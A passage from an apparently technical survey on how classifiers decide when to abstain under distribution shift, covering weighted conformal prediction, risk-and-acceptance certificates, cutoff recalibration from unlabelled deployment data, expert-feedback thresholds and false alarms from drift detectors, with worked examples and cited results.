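and the system abstains when p(x) is at most α. If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

This example uses five calibration scores and α = 40%, which is far too high for real use but suits such a small set. After launch, inputs like the lowest-scoring example are twice as common as before, and inputs like the two highest-scoring ones are half as common. The last two columns give the p-value of a new input that ties with each score and has a ratio of 1.

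| Calibration score | Density ratio | Ordinary p-value | Weighted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 83% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary rule rejects a score of 0.2 or 0.3 and puts the cutoff at 0.4. With weights, a score of 0.2 has a p-value of 50%, so the cutoff drops to 0.2. The lower cutoff makes sense because low scores have become normal.

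The proof follows the rank argument. Suppose we know the values of the six inputs, five old and one new, but not which one is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability, but under covariate shift the probability is proportional to the input's density ratio, so the proof uses shares of the total weight instead of counts. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. The density ratios need to be known only up to a constant factor, which cancels when each weight is divided by the total.

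Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using intervals that should miss the true value 10% of the time. After they shifted the test inputs, ordinary intervals missed 17.8% of the time. Weighting by the true ratios reduced this to 9.2%.

They then estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). This method needs deployment inputs but not their labels, and its intervals missed 9.0% of the time. The test was favourable because each input had only five numbers and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers tried assumes. Density ratios are much harder to estimate for photographs, which have thousands of pixels.

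Large ratios make the cutoff more variable even when they are exact, because a few examples then determine it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's ratio. If 900 of 1,000 calibration examples have a ratio of 0.5 and the other 100 have 5.5, the effective sample size is about 308. If 990 have a ratio of 0.5 and ten have 50.5, it is about 39. In the wing-noise data, ordinary intervals calibrated on a sample of the effective size varied about as much from trial to trial as the weighted ones did, so the rule seems to capture the added variability well.

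The new input's own ratio also affects its p-value. In the five-point example, an input with a ratio of 4 accounts for 4/9 (44%) of the total weight. Its p-value can't be below 40%, so the system accepts it whatever its score.

Weights can also correct an estimate of selective risk by counting each accepted calibration answer in proportion to its ratio. Aldirawi and colleagues use this weighting to extend their bound for many candidate cutoffs to known ratios. They add that estimated ratios would need a further allowance for estimation error. The 2024 textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* covers a related correction for label shift, in which classes become more or less common but look the same as before, and traces both corrections to weighted exchangeability.

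### Why weights cannot help with novel classes

The theorem requires that any input that can occur after launch could also have occurred at calibration. A novel class breaks this condition because its density at calibration is zero. Its density ratio is therefore infinite, and no reweighting of the calibration examples can represent it.

The weighted rule is counterproductive here because p(x) approaches 1 as w(x) grows, so the stranger an input looks, the further it is from being rejected. Estimating the ratios doesn't avoid this problem, since a classifier trained to spot deployment inputs will easily recognise a novel class that no calibration example resembles. Tibshirani and colleagues found that their random forests sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, so they capped the probability at 0.99. With equally large samples from calibration and deployment,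 the cap limits the ratio to 99. With 1,000 calibration examples whose average ratio is 1, an input at that limit still gets a p-value of at least 9%, so a system with α = 5% would never reject it.

The developer could leave novel inputs out of the deployment sample before estimating the ratios, but would first have to detect them.

### Certificates with a minimum acceptance rate

A system can meet a limit on selective risk by answering almost nothing, so customers usually also want it to answer a minimum share of requests, such as 60%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Certify or Refuse* when a developer can promise both under covariate shift. Their procedure tests a fixed list of cutoffs and either returns a cutoff with a certificate that both promises hold, with probability at least 1 − δ, or returns none.

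The guarantee on selective risk requires labelled calibration examples, weighted by their density ratios, because the risk depends on which answers are right. The guarantee on the acceptance rate after launch requires only unlabelled deployment inputs. Both need much more data as the required acceptance rate approaches the highest rate possible within the risk limit. Halving the gap to that maximum roughly quadruples the data needed, and simulations designed to match the theory agreed closely.

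If the developer knows only that the density ratios have an upper limit of 2 or more, no amount of data is always enough. The proof divides part of the input space into many tiny pairs of cells. In each pair, the classifier is wrong 75% of the time in one cell and 25% in the other. After launch, one cell of each pair becomes three times as common as the other. The error rate across the pairs is then 62.5% if the error-prone cells are the more common ones, and 37.5% if the safer cells are.

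Labelled calibration examples can show which cell in a pair is error-prone, and unlabelled deployment inputs can show which has become common. The developer needs both kinds of data from the same pair to tell whether the error-prone cell is the one that has become common. For any sample size, there could be so many pairs that the developer almost never gets both. Liu, Qiao and colleagues prove this result for a risk limit of 50% and a minimum acceptance rate of 50%. That risk limit is too lax for practical use, but the obstacle looks more general.

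To avoid this problem, they assume that the density ratio is constant within each of K regions chosen in advance. This again assumes known groups, since only the mix of regions can change. The developer estimates each region's ratio from the region's share of each of the two samples and adds a safety margin for estimation error. If ratios vary within a region in a way related to the classifier's mistakes, the certificate can be wrong, and the developer can't measure the resulting error from the unlabelled inputs alone.

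They audited the method on 1,024 simulated combinations of settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each.

| Method | Settings with certificates | Settings where it clearly broke its promise too often |
|---|---|---|
| Exact density ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated ratios, with safety margin | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |
| Weighted conformal rule | 40 | 40 |
| Risk limit only | 112 | 108 |

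The first two methods issued no false certificates. The last three have no guarantee for both promises together, so their failures don't contradict any theorem. Those failures show the risk of assuming that a weaker guarantee covers the stronger promise.

The version that a developer could use, with estimated ratios, was extremely cautious. It issued no certificates in at least 575 settings where the version with exact ratios issued some. In one setting, the version with exact ratios issued a certificate every time with 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576 to do the same. Certificates were also rarer with finer regions. With 1,048,576 examples, the method always issued a certificate for four regions, did so 72% of the time for eight, and never did for 16 or more. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of estimating the ratios, because the two versions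 also differ in other details.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues also tested the method on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and used NewsQA, a similar set based on news articles, as the deployment data. They required at most 10% errors and at least 60% acceptance. The method refused in all 1,000 resamples for each of the two models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

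The method refuses so often that a refusal alone is little evidence of whether the demand was reasonable. A separate check with the NewsQA labels suggests that it wasn't. At a 10% error limit, Llama could answer only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. Even at a 20% limit, DeepSeek could answer 52.5%. More data would not have helped, and the developer would have needed a better model or a less demanding target. Taking the estimates at face value led to a guarantee for Llama in 99.9% of the resamples, but the true error rate was about 28% each time.

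The paper also calculates how many inputs can come from a region with no calibration data before it becomes impossible to keep both promises. With the same demands, the limit is 46%. At that point, 54% of inputs are familiar, so the system has to accept another 6% from the unknown region to reach 60%. All of those extra answers could be wrong, which would make 6 errors in 60, or exactly 10%. This calculation generously assumes that the system recognises every input from the unknown region and makes no mistakes on familiar ones.

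## Resetting the cutoff from deployment data

Once a system is running, the developer can collect thousands of deployment inputs, though most will be unlabeled. The simplest way to use them is to repeat the quantile rule on a recent window, such as the last few thousand inputs.

In the example where every familiar score fell by half a standard deviation, the fixed cutoff of −1.645 rejected 12.6% of familiar inputs. Recomputing the quantile lowers the cutoff to −2.145 and brings the rate back to 5%. The developer doesn't need to know why the scores changed, because the method sets the overall rejection rate directly.

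However, that rate covers the whole stream, including any novel inputs. Suppose the familiar scores haven't drifted, but 10% of the stream is novel, with scores centred at −3. The original cutoff rejects 91% of these novel inputs. The re-taken quantile is about −3.03, which rejects 49% of them and only 0.1% of familiar inputs. A better score would hardly help, because rejecting 5% of the stream can remove at most half of the novel inputs when they make up 10% of it. Someone could get novel inputs through by flooding the system with low-scoring inputs.

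The false-rejection rate is much safer, because even if every rejected input were familiar, it would be at most α/(1 − π), or 5.6% here, apart from sampling error.

Recomputing the quantile on unlabelled deployment inputs doesn't control selective risk, because without labels we can't tell which answers are wrong. In Salem and colleagues' test with a reasoning prompt, the system accepted fewer answers but got more of them wrong. Recomputing the quantile would have lowered the cutoff, so the system would have accepted more answers.

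### Predicting a cutoff from unlabelled images

Mistakes often become more common as confidence falls. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, use this tendency to predict a new cutoff without new labels. They work with conformal prediction sets, where the cutoff decides which classes are probable enough to enter the set. The set should miss the right class for at most a share α of inputs. After a shift it misses more often, but calibrating the *old* data to some stricter target β would give the right cutoff for the new data. The method estimates β as follows:

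1. Find the top softmax probability that a share α of the new inputs fall below.
2. Measure the share of old inputs below the same value. This is one estimate of β.
3. Find the value that a share α of the old inputs reach, and measure the share of new inputs that reach it. This is another estimate.
4. Take the smaller estimate and recalibrate on the old labelled data with that target.

For example, if 10% of new images score below 0.40 but only 3% of old images do, the estimate from step 2 is 3%. If that is the smaller estimate, the developer recalibrates so that the sets contain the right class for 97% of old images instead of 90%.

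Without recalibration, sets designed to contain the right class for 90% of ImageNet photographs contained it for only 38% or 64% of sketches of the same kinds of object, depending on how the sets were built. The method almost closed such gaps for the simplest kind of set on several shifts, including sketches, newly collected photographs and unseen breeds of known animals, but only narrowed them for a more elaborate kind. It also did better than regressions trained on 90 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet to predict the cutoff.

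Yilmaz and Heckel prove that one version of the method works for a simple kind of shift. A classifier uses two features, one that always indicates the right class and a cue that usually does. It gives some weight to the cue, so it makes mistakes only when the cue is misleading. The shift changes only how often that happens. The low-confidence inputs and the inputs whose sets miss the right class all come from the group with a misleading cue. If that group becomes three times as common, both shares triple, so β is a third of α. Developers can therefore infer the change in missed classes, which they can't observe, from the change in low confidence.

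Other shifts can break this link. If mistakes become twice as common at every score, the distribution of scores stays the same, so the method sets β equal to α and leaves the cutoff where it was. Yilmaz and Heckel acknowledge that no method can guarantee reliability in general from unlabelled examples.

### Correcting the quantile for novel inputs

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how far off a frozen cutoff can be and proposed a correction that allows for novel inputs in the stream. The tests covered 96 combinations of network, familiar data and novel data, using photographs, text and documents. A frozen cutoff meant to reject 10% of familiar inputs rejected 19.4% on average. Averages for the four network families were between 1.3 and 2.2 times the target. A cutoff set on held-out familiar test data rejected 10.0%.

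The frozen cutoff came from training data, which Balachandran describes as the only data a real deployment has, but developers can usually hold some examples out of training. The 19.4% therefore probably includes an error that an ordinary calibration set would have avoided, and it shouldn't be read as the typical effect of changes after launch.

Balachandran's correction estimates an upper bound on π, the share of novel inputs, and lowers the quantile to allow for it. About half of familiar inputs should have conformal p-values above 0.5, while few novel inputs should. With n recent inputs and failure probability δ in each sampling allowance, the steps are:

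1. Compute each recent input's p-value against the old familiar scores.
2. Double the number of p-values above 0.5, divide by n and subtract the result from 1. This estimates π.
3. Add √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) to get an upper bound, π⁺.
4. Compute the level α(1 − π⁺) − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) − 1/n.
5. Set τ at that quantile of the recent scores, use it for the next batch, then repeat with a fresh window.

For example, if n = 4,000, α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,800 p-values are above 0.5, the estimate of π is 1 − 3,600/4,000, or 10%. Adding the 4.3-point allowance from step 3 makes π⁺ 14.3%. Multiplying α by 1 − π⁺, or 0.857, gives 8.6%, and subtracting the 2.2 points in step 4 leaves 6.4%. The cutoff is therefore near the 256th-lowest of the 4,000 scores.

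The proof assumes the worst case, in which every rejected input is familiar. With high probability, the system rejects at most α(1 − π⁺) of the stream. Familiar inputs make up 1 − π of it, so the false-rejection rate is at most α(1 − π⁺)/(1 − π), which is no more than α if π⁺ is at least π. This argument holds however novel inputs score, but it requires the window to consist of independent draws from the current stream. Strict targets also need a large window. With a window of 4,000 and α = 2%, the allowance in step 4 is larger than the target, so the system would never abstain.

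The difficult part is ensuring that π⁺ really is an upper bound. Novel inputs with p-values above 0.5 look familiar and lower the estimate, while drift that lowers familiar scores raises it. Balachandran assumes that the second effect is at least as large as the first:

(1 − π) × (shortfall of familiar p-values above 0.5) ≥ π × (share of novel p-values above 0.5).

Suppose drift leaves 45% of familiar p-values above 0.5 instead of 50%, a shortfall of 5 points, and 20% of novel inputs also have p-values above 0.5. The condition then holds for any π up to 20%. The developer can't check the condition without labels, but can avoid relying on it by choosing a maximum π in advance. The guarantee then holds as long as the true π stays below that maximum.

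If this assumption fails, the false-rejection rate can rise only slightly when novel inputs are rare. The lowest possible π⁺ is zero, which gives the same bound as the plain re-taken quantile, α/(1 − π). At α = π = 10%, the false-rejection rate could then be as high as 11.1% instead of 10%.

Balachandran tested the correction in 1,695 runs where novel inputs made up at most 10% of the stream and the frozen cutoff rejected at least 12% of familiar inputs. The corrected cutoff rejected 4.2% of familiar inputs on average and 7.5% at most, so every run met the 10% target. It kept a median of 67% of the detection rate of a cutoff set on held-out familiar test data. The median was 78% for general-purpose image networks and 59% for text. In a repeat with new random seeds, the corrected cutoff rejected 4.3% of familiar inputs on average and kept a median of 63% of the detection rate.

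These runs favoured the method because they left out cases where drift raised familiar scores. The detection rates compared also come from cutoffs with different false-rejection rates, 4.2% and about 10%, so some of the lost detection comes from not using the full false-rejection allowance. Dropping the sampling allowance for π raised the retained share to 71%.

In 840 of the runs, novel inputs came in bursts, which violates the assumption of independent draws. The average false-rejection rate was still 4.1%. Balachandran also proves a version for inputs that arrive in dependent blocks. With blocks of 100 and a window of 4,000, however, its allowance is about 40 percentage points, so a system that used it with a 10% target would reject nothing.

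### Two streams that look identical

Some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Balachandran proves this by comparing two situations that produce the same unlabelled stream.

Suppose the old cutoff rejects the lowest-scoring 10% of familiar inputs, and 10,000 new inputs arrive. In one case, 9,500 of them are familiar and score as before, so 950 fall below the old cutoff. The other 500 are novel, with scores distributed exactly like those of the 950. In the other case, all 10,000 are familiar, but harmless drift has made low scores more common. In both cases, 1,450 inputs score below the old cutoff, and the full distribution of scores is the same.

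A method without labels has to choose its cutoff in the same way in both cases. To keep the false-rejection rate at 10% when all the inputs are familiar, it can reject only 1,000 of the 1,450. The novel inputs in the other case are spread among the 1,450 in the same way as the familiar ones, so it also catches only 1,000/1,450, or 69%, of them. The general limit on the detection rate is

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

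With labels, the developer could keep the old cutoff in the first situation and lower it in the second. In the first, the old cutoff would catch all 500 novel inputs while still rejecting 10% of familiar ones.

The limit falls quickly as novel inputs become more common. The last column shows the median share of detection that Balachandran's corrected cutoff retained.

| Share of novel inputs π | Limit at α = 10% | Retained in tests |
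|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 81% |
| 5% | 69% | 75% |
| 10% | 53% | 54% |

Two of the test results are above the limit. They don't contradict the theorem, because the limit applies to novel inputs that score exactly like the familiar tail, and those in the tests didn't. Balachandran acknowledges that, for the same reason, the overall result of 67% being close to the 69% limit doesn't mean the method is close to the best possible. The 69% isn't a minimum either, since novel inputs that score higher than the familiar tail can all be above the cutoff.

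### Detectors that learn from their own decisions

The methods so far use every recent input. Accepted inputs are more likely to be familiar, but recalibrating only on them leaves out the familiar inputs that scored low, so each update raises the cutoff. With α = 5%, the first update puts the cutoff at the fifth percentile of inputs that had already passed, so the system now rejects 9.75% of familiar inputs. After ten such updates it rejects 43%, even if the distribution of inputs hasn't changed.

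Detectors that update their scores can get into a similar loop. The OODD detector, for example, lowers the confidence score of any input that resembles an entry in its dictionary. Balachandran tested a detector of this type that adds a fixed fraction of each batch to its dictionary. When a batch contains no novel inputs, that fraction consists of familiar ones. Similar familiar inputs then look novel and are more likely to enter the dictionary next.

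If a share ρ of the dictionary is wrong, the wrong share of new additions is roughly a + bρ. Over time, ρ settles where the two shares are equal, at a/(1 − b). When 1% of inputs were novel, Balachandran measured a = 0.94 and b = 0.03, which implies that 97% of the dictionary ends up wrong. When half were novel, the values were a = 0.02 and b = 0.90, which implies 20%. The damage is therefore worst when novel inputs are rare, which is probably the usual case in deployment.

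When novel inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, the dictionary lowered AUROC by an average of 16 percentage points. The loss was 11 points with new random seeds. A detector that stored apparently *familiar* inputs lost about 3 points.

To fix this, Balachandran decides which inputs enter the dictionary by comparing them with a fixed reference set instead of the dictionary itself. In these tests, this kept the share of wrong entries at or below 11%, but detection showed almost no improvement over leaving the score unchanged.

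Drift hardly affects some scores, so their cutoffs need less updating. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, looked for fraudulent accounts by checking whether each account's features fit those of its neighbours in a network. Ordinary drift tends to change an account and its neighbours together, so their fit changes little. With a frozen cutoff and a 5% target, the false-rejection rate stayed close to 5% as the data drifted, but it rose to between 89% and 100% for a standard version of the model that ignored neighbours. The approach only works on data with meaningful connections between inputs.

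### Labels from the people who review rejections

A few labels are enough to tell Balachandran's two situations apart. Of the 1,450 low-scoring inputs, 500 are novel in the first situation and none are in the second. In the first situation, an expert who checks ten of these inputs at random has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one novel input.

Such labels may take little extra work to collect, because rejected inputs often go to a person anyway. Vishwakarma and colleagues use them to keep the miss rate below a limit, such as 5%. Their system starts with a cutoff so high that an expert examines every input. As labelled novel inputs accumulate, the system estimates the miss rate at each candidate cutoff, adds a margin for sampling error, and uses the lowest cutoff for which the total is within the limit.

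The expert also has to check some accepted inputs to find the novel ones the system missed. In the experiments, each accepted input had a 20% chance of review, so a novel input found this way counts as five. If the expert finds 80 novel inputs among the rejected and four among the sampled accepted ones, those four count as 20, and the estimated miss rate is 20 out of 100. The published proof divides by the true number of novel inputs so far, including those nobody checked, but a real system would have to estimate that number.

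Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate stays within the limit at all times after an initial period. The margin has to cover every candidate cutoff and every moment at once, because the system repeatedly checks the data and changes τ. The theorem assumes that the sources don't change. Changes in familiar inputs or in π don't affect the best cutoff, because the miss rate depends only on how novel inputs score.

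They measured the waiting time in simulations with a 5% limit on the miss rate, where the ideal cutoff would reject about 11% of familiar inputs. The last column gives the time until the miss rate was within 2.5 points of that limit, when the cutoff was no longer much stricter than necessary.

| Share of novel inputs π | Inputs before the first usable cutoff | Novel inputs among them | Inputs until close to the limit |
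|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 6,500 |

The system always needs about 354 novel inputs before it can accept anything on its own. If only 2.5% of inputs are novel, the expert has to label more than 14,000 inputs first.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the experiments allowed a failure probability of 20% and replaced the proved margin with a smaller one, whose constants were chosen by simulating coin tosses. With 100 candidate cutoffs and the same failure probability, the proved formula would require about 14,000 novel inputs. At π = 2.5%, finding that many would take more than half a million labels.

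On CIFAR-10, with several other image collections as novel data, the adaptive cutoff kept the miss rate below 5%, while a fixed cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar images missed far more. Leaving out the margin for sampling error led to violations of this limit. Using labels only to reset the cutoff can't separate overlapping scores, however. In the earlier example with novel scores centred at −1, any cutoff that catches 95% of novel inputs also rejects 74% of familiar ones. *ASAT* (2025), a later method, addresses this by using the same kind of feedback to relearn the confidence score as well as the cutoff.

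A new kind of novel input can push the rate of misses above the limit until enough labels arrive. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by switching from novel images of digits, house numbers and textures to images of objects and scenes. Old labels then gave a misleading estimate, so the researchers used only the latest 5,000 or 10,000 labelled novel inputs. The smaller window adapted faster, but its larger margin for sampling error kept the cutoff stricter than necessary. The system can also restart when it detects a change and send everything to the expert again, but this prevents misses only after detection.

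### Alarms that signal a shift

If regular labelling is too expensive, the developer can leave τ unchanged and watch for signs that it needs checking. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) base an alarm on the acceptance rate in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. They use held-out familiar examples to compute ten cutoffs with different target acceptance rates, and a lower bound on the expected rate at each cutoff. They then measure the acceptance rates in a window of new inputs, average the amounts by which these fall below their bounds, and test whether the average is above zero.

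Using ten cutoffs helps because a shift may not show up at the one in use. In an example with images from ImageNet-O, the acceptance rate was normal at the cutoff meant to accept 90% of inputs, and the largest shortfall was around the 40% cutoff. Someone who monitored only the rejection rate at the 90% cutoff would have missed the change.

The acceptance-rate alarm stores only ten cutoffs and bounds, so checking a window takes under a millisecond. The best competing method took 95 seconds because it compared each window with a million stored examples. With windows of 50 images, the alarm had an AUROC above 90% for all three networks tested. For ResNet-50, a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of unshifted windows missed 17% of shifted ones.

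At a false-alarm rate of 5% per window, a system that receives 10,000 inputs a day and checks them in windows of 50 would raise about ten false alarms daily. The developer also has to set the alarm's threshold without the shifted windows used in the benchmark. The bounds don't solve this problem, because they apply to the expected acceptance rate, not the rate in a small window. If the expected rate is exactly 90%, a window of 50 falls below 90% about 38% of the time by chance.

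In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) counted false alarms from five detectors over 30 simulated days with no drift, using census records with 14 features. The detectors compared each day's inputs with a fixed reference set. One was the population stability index, which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm for three of the detectors.

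| Daily inputs | Population stability index | Classifier that tells old from new | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The index did badly on small batches because its usual alarm level, 0.2, doesn't depend on batch size. With ten histogram bins and 50 inputs, sampling noise alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each feature, and any of the 14 features can trigger the alarm.

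A low false alarm rate doesn't make a detector useful if it misses real changes. The maximum mean discrepancy detector almost never gave a false alarm, but it also detected almost none of the shifts Singh introduced, even those that added 20 years to people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, had a detection rate of up to 90%.

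Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction for testing many features greatly reduces false alarms but makes real shifts harder to detect. That trade-off is plausible, but the detailed results show identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days, far more than the 0.2 to 0.4 days reported for the uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so the software may already have been applying a correction.
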